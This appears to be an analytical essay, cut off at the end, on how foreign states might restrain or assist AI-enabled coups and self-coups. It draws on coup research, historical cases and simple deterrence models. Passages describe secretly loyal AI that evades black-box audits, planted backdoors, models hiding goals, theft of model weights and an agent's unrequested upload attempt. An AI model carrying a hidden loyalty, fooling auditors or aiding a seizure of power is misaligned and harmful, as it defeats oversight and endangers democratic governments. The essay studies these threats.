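# Do foreign rivals restrain or assist domestic seizures of power using advanced AI?

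## What a seizure of power requires, and where other states can affect it

To seize power is to take or keep control of a state by unlawful means. Soldiers, officials, company leaders or the sitting ruler may attempt it. Seizures have usually depended on many people, including troops to occupy the capital and civil servants to keep the ministries running, and the difficulty of winning those people over has protected many governments. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove much of that difficulty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI that outperforms top human experts to take over a state, including an established democracy.

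Foreign governments have sponsored some seizures of power and opposed others. Their role matters more with AI because the countries leading its development are great powers with rivals that watch them closely. A rival might deter a seizure by threatening the people who plan it, or make one easier by backing a faction or giving a ruler grounds to demand emergency powers. Which effect is stronger depends first on what a seizure needs to succeed.

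### Coups, self-coups and AI-enabled seizures

A coup is an illegal attempt by people within the state or its armed forces to remove the sitting ruler. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* uses nearly the same definition, and much later research relies on its count. They include only open attempts and leave out plots and rumors, partly because governments have reason to invent these to justify repression. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Foreigners may help, but only in a supporting role. The overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 therefore counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, although the US Central Intelligence Agency was heavily involved. The fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 does not count, because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

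Under these rules, Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. Africa accounts for 169 of the attempts, the Americas for 145 and Europe for only 12, so the figures provide little direct evidence about great powers. Powell and Thyne still update the series, and in August 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a wider definition and lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including 281 conspiracies.

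A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting ruler to remove the limits on his or her power. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their count. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 between 1950 and 2022, counting only sudden moves. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses the broader term "executive coup", which also covers gradually dismantling courts and legislatures. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020, with no agreed date for the change. Davidson thinks rich democracies are well protected against military coups but noticeably less protected against their own heads of government.

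In an AI-enabled seizure, AI systems do work that would otherwise need many willing people. A colonel who asks a chatbot for advice but still has to win over troops is attempting an ordinary coup. An AI-enabled seizure may be a coup or a self-coup, and a general, a president or the head of an AI company could attempt one.

### Why a seizure turns on guesses about other people

Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone who leads so many people has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. Coup leaders likewise need people to accept their rule if they are to govern the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent had spread through much of society.

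Before that stage, plotters have to get through the first hours, when numbers matter less than one might expect. In *Seizing power*, Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data covering 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. He rejects the idea that a coup is won by the stronger side, like a battle, or by the more popular side, like an election. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They joined the side they expected to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

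Before a coup, officers may dislike the ruler, but each obeys because they expect the others to obey. The plotters have to make officers expect each other to support the coup instead. They occupy the broadcaster and a few prominent buildings and announce that the army is already behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes more believable, and more officers fall in line. Some plotters have called senior commanders to a meeting and told them that everyone present had agreed to the coup, and nobody objected. Davidson explains in the AXRP interview that a tenth of the army may be enough if the remaining officers, most of them loyal, cannot find out that the others are loyal too. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, adds that once a government has survived an attempt, officers know that it is fairly strong, and each becomes less willing to move because they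 expect the others to hold back.

In the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, the same process worked against the plotters. In Singh's account, they had far more force than the supporters of Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who resisted the coup. Yeltsin's side spread word that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off the assault on the parliament building, and soon lost.

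Orbach accepts the coordination account but thinks Singh takes it too far. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data begin only in 1950. Three failed coups weaken Singh's claims that ideology does not matter and that civilians seldom do. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler failed once it became known that he was alive, because both sides believed that the troops would not turn against a living Führer. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebels held much of the city center until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases do less damage to the coordination account itself. Hitler's survival and the emperor's order mattered largely because every officer could predict how the others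 would respond.

Statistical work has not settled how much broad participation helps a coup. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, found that 71 of 82 attempts with popular participation succeeded, or 87 percent, against 55 percent of those they classed as neither popular nor conspiratorial. But crowds may join coups that are already winning, which would produce the same gap. (All 198 attempts they classed as conspiratorial failed, probably because the category consists of plots that the authorities foiled.) Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues nearly the opposite, that arms, command and closeness to the ruler matter and extra numbers add nothing.

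### Which human vetoes AI would remove

Everyone whose cooperation a plotter needs can obstruct the plot. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and engineers can go to the press. Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that would each weaken this protection.

AI systems have singular loyalty if they are openly built to obey one leader or a small group. When they replace people, subordinates can no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and their makers might train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. Settling that would be difficult, because leaders do hold lawful authority and there is no agreed rule for how a machine should act when courts and presidents dispute what the law is. A president could also get around refusals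 in civilian ministries by replacing reluctant staff with software.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve everyone but covertly serves one party. The secrecy keeps inspectors, purchasers and legislators from rejecting a system they would have refused had they known. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to attempt this. Once AI systems design their successors, an executive who controls one generation could have it plant the same loyalty in later ones, until some of them reach the armed forces. A foreign adversary could attempt this too. They expect the major adversaries to have insiders in each other's top AI projects, and a few insiders backed by a national cyber program could achieve a good deal.

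Exclusive access means that only a small group can use the most capable AI. If many groups had equally good systems, they could check one another's plans, expose hidden loyalties and answer force with force. A group with exclusive access faces no such opposition. It also faces few potential whistleblowers, because a project in which AI does the research has few human researchers left to object. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software advances alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the four months after AI research becomes fully automated, in which case a lead of a few months would be very large. Davidson and colleagues also list evidence against such concentration. Only four groups appear among those training the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, compared with more than twenty after 2020. 80,000 Hours also accepts that competition could keep strong AI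 available to many groups.

The three features reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI inside a company can build secretly loyal AI for the company's customers to use. Exclusive access to a superhuman adviser helps a ruler work out which machines would obey an illegal order. Secretly loyal systems can do poor work for everyone except their master, which in practice gives the master exclusive access to their full abilities.

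AI also changes the coordination a coup requires. Davidson argues that control of a tenth of military machines would be enough if the rest had instructions to stand still in a constitutional crisis. Coups succeed when the uncommitted do nothing, so such instructions could help a plotter, even though designers might think of inaction as the safe default.

All this requires AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, as Davidson and colleagues stress, though developers have since closed part of the gap. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The leading companies have stronger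 models than any they have released, which is a mild form of exclusive access. But several of them compete closely, and the best freely downloadable models are only some months behind. The rest of the scenario is still hypothetical. No army has replaced its soldiers with machines able to hold a capital city, and no government depends on AI so fully that its officials' refusals would no longer matter. Researchers have trained models that conceal a simple goal until they can act on it, but a system that pursues one person's interests flexibly, in every situation, and still passes inspection remains a conjecture.

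### A simple rule for when a plotter acts

A small calculation helps to show where foreign influence enters. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no dataset. Let p be the chance that a seizure succeeds, B the plotter's gain from success, and C the loss from failure, with both measured against doing nothing. The expected result of acting is pB − (1 − p)C. That is positive, and the plotter acts, when

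p > C / (B + C).

Suppose the plotter's gain from success, B, is 10 and the loss from failure, C, is 40, because failure means prison or death. The plotter then needs a chance of success above 40/50, or 0.80. Foreign sanctions that halve the gain raise this threshold to 40/45, about 0.89. If a foreign promise of asylum instead cuts the loss to 10, the threshold falls to 10/20, or 0.50. If AI raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.85, the attempt becomes worthwhile for the plotter without sanctions, but not with them.

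| Foreign action | B | C | Threshold | Acts at p = 0.30? | Acts at p = 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| Sanctions halve the gain | 5 | 40 | 0.89 | No | No |
| Asylum cuts the loss | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Sanctions and asylum | 5 | 10 | 0.67 | No | Yes |

Without foreign action, AI turns a plan that nobody would try into one worth trying. Sanctions of the assumed size are enough to stop it, but that result depends heavily on the plan's chance of success. To deter the plotter, sanctions have to remove about 30 percent of the gain if the chance of success is 0.85, 79 percent if it is 0.95, and about 96 percent if it is 0.99. As AI brings the plotter closer to certain success, threats to reduce the gain deter less, and more depends on whether outsiders can lower the chance of success.

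A leader can also lose something by doing nothing, as when a president who obeys the law expects to go on trial after leaving office. If inaction is worth V, the threshold becomes (C + V)/(B + C), and with V at −20 it falls from 0.80 to 0.40. An offer of foreign asylum that holds only if the president leaves office peacefully raises V and discourages a self-coup, but one that also covers a failed attempt lowers C and encourages it.

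Baker and colleagues derive the same threshold, in different symbols, for everyone deciding whether to join a coup. In the simplest version of their model, where officers can judge a government's strength almost exactly, the government falls if the share of potential participants needed to topple it is below B/(B + C). With the numbers above, that is 20 percent. If foreign sanctions halve the followers' gain, B, the threshold drops to 11 percent, so coups that need between 11 and 20 percent of potential participants now fail. Foreign pressure on followers can thus defeat a coup even when it does not deter the plotter. AI that replaces followers reduces the number of people needed, and when that number reaches zero, a foreign government can influence only the leaders' own gains and losses.

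The success rate of coups suggests that a loss four times the gain, as in the values of 10 and 40, would be unusually severe. Capozza argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate, which is close to one half, reflects their own balance of risk and reward. Under the rule, a threshold of one half means that B and C are about equal. This inference is rough, since plotters misjudge their chances and some act with odds well above the minimum. Success rates can also mislead, because successful deterrence reduces the number of attempts but can raise the success rate of those that remain, as only the plotters with better odds go ahead. Powell and Thyne counted just 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, of which 12 succeeded. Deterrence could produce this pattern, but so could many other changes, and 18 cases are few.

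### Before, during and after the attempt

Most of the ways a foreign state can affect a seizure of power come before the attempt. It can raise one faction's chance of success by giving it money, weapons, intelligence or AI systems. Planting a secret loyalty in another country's AI would likewise help a plotter whom the foreign state controls. Threats and promises change what plotters expect to gain or lose. A state may also change the odds unintentionally, if the danger it poses leads a neighbor to rush to automate its armed forces or to give its leader wider powers.

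An ordinary coup may leave only hours in which to act, so what officers believe matters more than what a distant army could do. A foreign government that promptly recognizes the plotters, or declares that they have failed, gives every undecided officer a hint about what the others will think. Orbach notes that plotters can no longer silence every source of news, including foreign television. In a seizure carried out by machines, such signals would reach fewer undecided people. An outside power would have to act on the machines, for instance by sabotage, or on the few humans who direct them.

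After a seizure of power, outsiders can withhold recognition, trade and aid, or send troops to reverse it. Tucker and Aya (2026), in *Political Fragility*, estimate that a coup lowers economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by around five points in total over the following five years, and they find that sanctions are an important reason in many cases. A plotter who foresees such losses will count them in B if they fall on the new rulers and not only on the population. AI could weaken this pressure. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, observe that economic or military challenges from rival countries have often led to changes of leadership, and that a self-reinforcing lead in AI might end such challenges. Davidson and colleagues expect outside powers to be able to prevent permanent rule by a group that controls only one state, unless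 non-interference treaties stop them.

What a foreign government wants and can do also depends on its relationship with the country concerned. A rival competes with that country for security or influence, and may fear a reckless new ruler or welcome the disorder. An ally has agreed to cooperate in defense and usually values continuity, which can make it slow to punish whoever takes power. A patron supplies and protects a weaker government, its client, and can withdraw that support. A guarantor has promised by treaty to uphold another state's constitution, which gives it a legal ground for intervening that the others lack. One state can fill several of these roles, such as patron and guarantor. The United States and China have rivals and, to differing degrees, allies, but neither has a patron whose supplies it could not do without or a guarantor with a right to restore its constitution. Much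 of the historical evidence on foreign influence concerns clients, so it applies to a great power only where a rival could exert the same pressure without a patron's leverage.

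## Foreign backing for one faction inside a country

A foreign government that wants a different ruler in another country can find and help people there who want the same thing. It rarely has to give them a motive, but it can change their chance of success (p), their gain (B), their loss from failure (C), or the value of doing nothing (V).

### What a sponsor supplies

Foreign money mainly raises the plotter's chance of success, p. It pays for newspapers, crowds and the cooperation of officers, as French money did for Gustav III of Sweden before his coup in 1772. But a subsidy that arrives whether or not the plotter acts also raises the value of waiting, V, so it can encourage people to go on plotting indefinitely. Information raises p by showing which units are loyal and when the police are about to make arrests. Arms matter most if the two sides will fight, and less in a coup that depends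 on what officers expect one another to do.

A foreign sponsor's promise of recognition increases what the plotters stand to gain, since a new government that can borrow, trade and buy weapons abroad is more likely to last. If the sponsor announces recognition while officers are still undecided, the plotters' chance of success rises too. An offer of refuge reduces what they stand to lose if they fail.

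Several kinds of foreign help can together lead to an attempt that none of them would lead to alone. The plotter in the earlier example had a 0.30 chance of success and needed 0.80 to act. Suppose foreign money raises the chance to 0.55, which is still too low. Refuge lowers the threshold to 0.50, as before, but without the money the chance is still only 0.30. With both, the plotter acts because the 0.55 chance exceeds the 0.50 threshold.

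Foreign help can also hurt the plotters if it becomes known. Their opponents can call them traitors, which makes officers less willing to join and punishment more severe. Sponsors therefore prefer to keep their help secret, but this limits what they can do. For example, a private promise to recognize the new government may encourage the leaders of a coup, but it cannot sway officers who do not know about it.

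### Germany and the Bolsheviks in 1917

In early 1917 Germany was fighting Russia in the east and Britain and France in the west, and it wanted Russia out of the war. A revolution in March removed the tsar, but the new Provisional Government kept fighting. Vladimir Lenin, who led the Bolshevik party from exile in Zurich, opposed both the war and the Provisional Government. He could not expect Britain or France to let him travel home.

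The German foreign ministry and army command agreed to let Lenin cross Germany in 1917. He left Zurich on April 9 with about thirty other people, after German officials had promised not to check the passengers' papers. Lenin insisted on such terms because he knew the journey would make him look like he was working with Germany. A week later he was in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, calling for an end to the war and no support for the Provisional Government. Many Bolsheviks there had been ready to tolerate that government, but he won the party over within weeks. Germany let several hundred other exiles through later that spring, including some of Lenin's socialist opponents, so the journey alone does not show that he was a German agent.

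German funding of the Bolsheviks is harder to assess. In April 1917 the German treasury approved 5 million marks for political work in Russia. That December the foreign minister, Richard von Kühlmann, reported that a steady flow of German funds had allowed the Bolsheviks to build up their newspaper, *Pravda*, though he had reason to exaggerate his ministry's success. These and other German documents, which the historian Zbyněk Zeman published in 1958, leave little doubt that Germany spent money on Russian revolutionaries. Historians still disagree about how much reached the party and how much difference it made. Semion Lyandres studied the intercepted telegrams that the Provisional Government had used as evidence of German funding, and concluded in 1995 that they recorded ordinary trade, with money flowing out of Russia.

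The accusation of German backing alone did the Bolsheviks serious damage. In July 1917, during armed demonstrations in Petrograd, officials showed neutral regiments what they said was proof of Lenin's German ties. Some of them then sided with the government. Lenin fled to Finland, and the authorities arrested other Bolshevik leaders. The party recovered because of events that Germany did not control. General Lavr Kornilov's failed move on Petrograd in September discredited the army command and led the government's supporters to arm Bolshevik workers. By November few soldiers in the capital would defend the Provisional Government, and the Bolsheviks seized power.

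Germany had to use force to get the peace terms it wanted. The Bolsheviks agreed to an armistice in December but then refused the German conditions. Leon Trotsky, their chief negotiator, announced that Russia would stop fighting but would not sign a treaty, and the German army resumed its advance. In March 1918 the Bolsheviks accepted the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk. Under the treaty, Russia lost about a third of the old empire's population and most of its coal mines. Germany moved more than forty divisions west for its spring offensive, though it kept roughly a million men in the east to hold the territory it had gained.

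Germany never controlled the government it had helped. The Soviet ambassador, Adolf Joffe, passed money and pamphlets to German revolutionaries until Germany expelled him in early November 1918. The Kaiser fell a few days later, and the Bolsheviks canceled the treaty that same month. German policy achieved its aim of getting Russia out of the war because Lenin already wanted to leave it. Where his aims differed from Germany's, Germany could rely only on its army.

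### Iran in 1953

In Iran the sponsors organized much more of the plot themselves. In 1951 Prime Minister Mosaddeq had nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held a majority stake. Britain wanted to recover its position and discourage other countries from following Iran's example. President Eisenhower's administration said it feared that Iran's economic crisis would bring the communist Tudeh party to power, but the historian Ervand Abrahamian argues that the administration, like Britain, cared more about control of oil. Iran had closed the British embassy in October 1952, so the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) took the lead, using Britain's Iranian contacts as well as its own.

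The plan required the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, to sign one decree dismissing Mosaddeq and another appointing General Fazlollah Zahedi in his place. The Shah hesitated for weeks, and signed after repeated assurances that Britain and the United States stood behind him. On the night of August 15 an officer of the imperial guard took the dismissal decree to Mosaddeq's house. Mosaddeq had received a warning, and his troops arrested the officer. Zahedi went into hiding, and the Shah fled to Baghdad and then to Rome. CIA headquarters judged that the operation had failed and told its officers to stop.

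Kermit Roosevelt, who ran the operation in Tehran, stayed and continued it. He and his Iranian contacts spread copies of the decrees to show soldiers and the public that the Shah had dismissed Mosaddeq. Hired crowds marched in the Tudeh's name alongside the party's real supporters, and the disorder frightened many Iranians. On August 19 other crowds came out for the Shah. Soldiers and tanks joined them. By evening they had taken the radio station and Mosaddeq's house, and Zahedi became prime minister.

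Historians disagree about who was responsible for that day's result. Mark Gasiorowski considers the CIA's part essential. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, and Ray Takeyh give more weight to senior clerics who had turned against Mosaddeq and to officers who acted on their own initiative. Donald Wilber's internal CIA history from 1954 gives the agency much of the credit, but Wilber had helped design the plan.

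The two views conflict less if one separates the attempt from its success. The Shah probably would not have signed the decrees without foreign assurances, and without the decrees his supporters would have lacked a common cause that officers could treat as a lawful order. So foreigners did a great deal to bring about the attempt. But its success on August 19 depended on Iranian officers and crowds, and the CIA could not have moved army units whose commanders were unwilling.

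Britain and the United States both got a friendlier government in Iran, but Britain gave up its oil monopoly there. Under the 1954 settlement, the former Anglo-Iranian Oil Company held 40 percent of the consortium that ran Iran's oil, and American companies held another 40 percent. The Shah remained an American partner until 1979, yet in 1973 he helped lead the push for much higher oil prices.

### How often American sponsorship worked

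The Bolshevik revolution and the Iranian coup are famous partly because they succeeded, which makes them a poor guide to how often sponsorship works. *Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, is the first systematic count of American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. O'Rourke used archives to identify 64 covert attempts between 1947 and 1989, compared with six open ones. In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, she reports that 39 of the 64 (61 percent) failed to replace their targets. Most operations did not stay secret, as War on the Rocks (2019) notes in discussing the book, and the failures worsened already bad relations. Even when the American-backed side took power, relations did not improve as Washington had expected.

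The overall success rate covers very different kinds of operation. In a 2016 article for the *Washington Post*, based on an earlier count of 66 covert attempts, O'Rourke reported that 9 of 14 sponsored coups succeeded, compared with 5 of 36 efforts to help militant groups. Parties that the United States backed in elections won about three quarters of the time. The 64 percent success rate for sponsored coups is higher than the roughly 50 percent that Powell and Thyne found for coups in general. But even if sponsorship made no difference, 14 attempts would produce nine or more successes about one time in five. Sponsors may also pick the plots that already look most likely to succeed.

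American operations against major communist states went much worse. In the early Cold War the United States backed armed groups in the Soviet Union, China and Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe, but brought down none of the governments. These governments had large police forces and tight borders, and they were looking for this kind of interference. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, also attributes the failures to the way American agencies planned operations together. Earlier explanations stressed poor intelligence, political constraints and the difficulty of working through local partners.

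### Foreign training of officers

A state can also strengthen a faction without meaning to. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, studied American training of foreign officers in 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found that it roughly doubled the risk of a coup. They reason that a ruler can redirect money or equipment to units that protect the government, but skills and prestige stay with the officers who acquire them, so training strengthens the army relative to the ruler.

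Their evidence came from only two programs, chiefly International Military Education and Training (IMET), which teaches respect for civilian control. Theodore McLauchlin, Lee Seymour and Simon Pierre Boulanger Martel later assembled data on all 34 American programs, which trained more than 2.3 million people between 1999 and 2016. Inkstick Media reports that they found the link with coups held for IMET but for none of the other programs. One of these, a set of regional centers for security studies, also takes senior officers, so rank alone does not explain the difference. IMET may make officers more willing to attempt coups, or it may attract officers who were already likely to attempt them.

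The content of the training also seems to matter. *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* (Scharpf and Savage, 2025) uses records of 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, a US academy for Latin American soldiers. Courses in counterinsurgency, which is directed at enemies inside the country, increased soldiers' political influence, while courses in conventional warfare strengthened civilian control. *Foreign Military Training and Coups d'État*, a survey of the field, describes the results as mixed and notes that most studies ignore differences between donors. Great-power rivals do not train one another's officers on any scale, so this evidence applies more directly to allies and clients.

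### Why sponsors lose control

Once a faction has seized power, it depends less on its foreign sponsor because it has its own treasury and army. It also governs a population that may resent foreign influence. Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke argued in 2016 that leaders who owe their position to foreigners face two sets of demands. If they satisfy the sponsor, they may lose support at home, and if they satisfy people at home, they come into conflict with the sponsor. Lenin put domestic demands ahead of his sponsor's almost at once, and the Shah moved in that direction over two decades.

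A second small calculation, again only an illustration, gives the sponsor's side. Let d be the amount by which help raises the faction's chance of success, and q the chance that the faction, once in power, does what the sponsor wants. The sponsor gains G if it does and loses H if it does not. Let K be the cost of helping, including retaliation if the help comes to light. Helping is worthwhile when

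d × [qG − (1 − q)H] > K.

If d is 0.25, G is 20, H is 10 and K is 2, the sponsor should help only if q is above 0.60. If K falls to 0.5, a q above 0.40 is enough. Germany and Russia were already at war in 1917, so Germany had little to fear from exposure (a low K) and could accept an unreliable partner (a low q). Between nuclear-armed rivals at peace, K could be very large, and a sponsor would need either a highly dependable faction or a way to hide its role.

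### What a foreign state could supply with AI

A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of an unreleased model and give them to a faction. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The theft would make a seizure of power more likely if the faction's opponents had nothing comparable. It could also make a seizure less likely by giving the opposition a copy of the best model when a president or company would otherwise have exclusive access to it.

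Developers do not assume they can stop a determined state. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its model weights in May 2025, it did not require that protection to withstand state programs aimed specifically at the company. In a joint advisory of September 2026, US agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had collected the outputs of American models on an industrial scale and trained their own models on them. This copying transfers some abilities but not the weights, so it is weak evidence about how easily a state could steal an unreleased model.

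A state could also supply its own models. In November 2026 Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published a joint investigation by the two US House committees they chair, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It examined American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an Airbnb assistant built on a Chinese model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash said that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months. The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of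 federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

The investigation's five findings concern how widely firms use Chinese models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers copied the abilities of American models, Beijing's strategy of creating dependence, and growing security risks. None of the findings is that Beijing has supplied an American faction with AI or can send commands to a model running on American servers. The investigation produced a classified annex, so the public evidence may be incomplete. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. A firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can keep running them if relations break down, so Beijing has less leverage than it would with a service it could switch off.

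The investigation shows that a faction might not need a sponsor to get capable AI. The chairmen cite an American developer's report that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, was considered too dangerous for general release. But a model that everyone can download gives no faction an advantage over its opponents. A sponsor would have to offer something better, and Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep its most sensitive models within the country. Beijing could make an exception for a faction it favored, but the faction might then leak or resell the model.

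A foreign state could instead plant a secret loyalty in systems that another country already uses, and experiments suggest that the buyer might not notice. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model almost never discovered a planted loyalty to a particular politician unless they already knew whom it favored, whereas checks of the training data did expose it. People who download a foreign model usually receive the weights without the training data, so they can't run the more effective check. However, the loyalty in these experiments covered only one kind of situation, and a model like that is far from one that could help run a coup.

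Evidence from models in real use is suggestive at most. Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of AI models, tested a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's programs were 19 percent more likely to be vulnerable to attack when the customer was an American defense contractor than when it was a Chinese one, according to *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire 2026). Earlier, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time, and that politically sensitive details, such as a mention of Tibet, raised that rate by up to half (CEIAS, *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*). Such differences could be deliberate or a side effect of training models to follow Beijing's political line.

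In October 2026 another Alibaba model tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address during a task that did not call for it. The AI company Cohere, which was running the test, blocked the connection. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (Check Point, 2026) describes 64 replays of the incident. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied, which fits a confused model better than one with a fixed hidden instruction. China has voiced similar suspicions about American AI, alleging a "security backdoor" in Anthropic's coding tool in July 2026 (CNA, *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026).

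Hacking automated forces would give a foreign state the most direct influence. If AI systems ran much of an army, an intruder who disabled the loyal part for a few hours could raise a faction's chance of success more than any amount of money could. The risk depends on how easily outsiders can redirect such systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organization, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is weak evidence about military systems, because armies can isolate their systems far better than most companies do. A foreign state that openly commanded the machines would be carrying out an invasion. It would still need local people to give the orders and govern afterward if it wanted to pass the result off as a domestic change of government.

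### Whether loyal AI would keep a faction obedient

AI that is loyal to the faction's leader would make the sponsor's problem worse. The leader would no longer depend on soldiers and officials, and with a reliable army of machines would also need less foreign protection. The AI would raise q only if it were loyal to the sponsor.

The sponsor could keep the model on its own computers and threaten to switch it off, much as an arms supplier can withhold spare parts or ammunition. The threat would work until the new government had a substitute. The government would have a strong reason to find one, and the best freely available models are only months behind the leading ones. Constant traffic with foreign computers would also be hard to hide from an opponent looking for evidence of treason.

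The foreign backer could avoid that traffic by handing over the weights of a model with a hidden loyalty. But the faction could then retrain the model, and nobody knows how well the loyalty would survive. The evidence from censorship is mixed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model derived from one of DeepSeek's that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the original had denied. Yet CEPA, a research organization, cites a Swedish-funded study of models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese originals, which found none completely free of Chinese information controls. A loyalty designed to survive retraining might last longer than censorship does.

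Even a loyalty that survived would have to cover situations that nobody foresaw. In April 1917, Germany would have instructed an AI system loyal to it to get Russia out of the war. By the autumn of 1918, Germany also needed Russia to stop funding German revolutionaries. A loyalty to one fixed aim would have failed at that point, and researchers have yet to demonstrate a loyalty that adapts to its master's changing interests.

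If the faction's leaders suspected that the sponsor's AI would rule through them, they would expect a smaller gain B, and some would refuse the offer. In the earlier example, a plotter with a 0.85 chance of success acts when B is 10 and C is 40, but not when B is 7 or less. Leaders who are desperate or easily deceived would therefore be more likely to accept sponsor-loyal AI than leaders with good prospects of their own.

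If it did work, it would encourage sponsorship. If q rises from 0.40 to 0.80 in the sponsor's calculation, a plan that was not worth its cost of 2 becomes worth 3.5 before subtracting that cost. A sponsor only needs to believe that q is high, and American planners kept backing covert operations for four decades even though most of those operations failed.

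## Foreign threats to punish or reverse a seizure

Foreign governments that prefer the existing order can threaten plotters instead of paying them. A threat deters a coup only if the plotters hear it before they commit, believe the foreign government will act on it, and expect to suffer from it personally. It has to come early because an attempt is hard to abandon. A general who does nothing before the coup starts keeps his rank, but if he joins and backs out a few hours later, he may be tried for treason. The value of inaction, V, has then fallen, so even poor odds can justify going on.

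Threats to punish a seizure of power can be hard to believe because punishment also hurts the government that imposes it, which may lose trade, military bases or help against terrorism. And sanctions on a whole economy may barely hurt officers who control the customs posts.

### Threats to punish and threats to reverse

Foreign governments can threaten to make power less valuable to the new rulers, or to remove them. The plotter in the earlier example gains 10 from success (B), loses 40 from failure (C), and has a 0.85 chance of success with the help of AI. If foreign governments threaten sanctions that would halve the gain, the plotter gives up only if the plotter thinks the sanctions are at least 59 percent likely.

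Now suppose they threaten to reverse the seizure, and that a reversed seizure costs the plotter as much as a failed one. Let r be the chance of reversal as the plotter sees it. The chance of lasting success falls from p to p(1 − r), and the plotter acts only if

p(1 − r) > C / (B + C).

A 6 percent chance of reversal (r) is enough to deter this plotter. If AI raises the chance of success at home (p) to 0.99, sanctions that halve the gain do not deter even when they are certain, but a 19 percent chance of reversal still does. These figures are low because failure is so costly in the example. If the gain from success (B) equals the cost of failure (C), r has to be about 41 percent when p is 0.85 and 49 percent when p is 0.99. Even so, as AI makes success at home more certain, a believable threat of reversal loses far less of its deterrent effect than sanctions do, though the main difficulty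 is making the threat believable.

Foreign governments control part of what a plotter stands to gain. As Open Society Foundations (2005) noted, whoever rules a country can borrow in its name, and later governments have to repay the debt or lose access to credit. Being able to borrow this way makes seizing power more attractive, and lenders could refuse to make the loans.

### Paraguay in April 1996

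President Juan Carlos Wasmosy of Paraguay owed his party's nomination to General Lino Oviedo, the army commander, and by 1996 the two were in open conflict. On April 20 an aide told the American ambassador, Robert Service, that Wasmosy would dismiss Oviedo two days later. Service recalls in *Forestalling a Democracy Crisis in Paraguay* that his staff drafted a statement of support in case of trouble. Oviedo refused to step down unless Wasmosy and the vice president resigned too.

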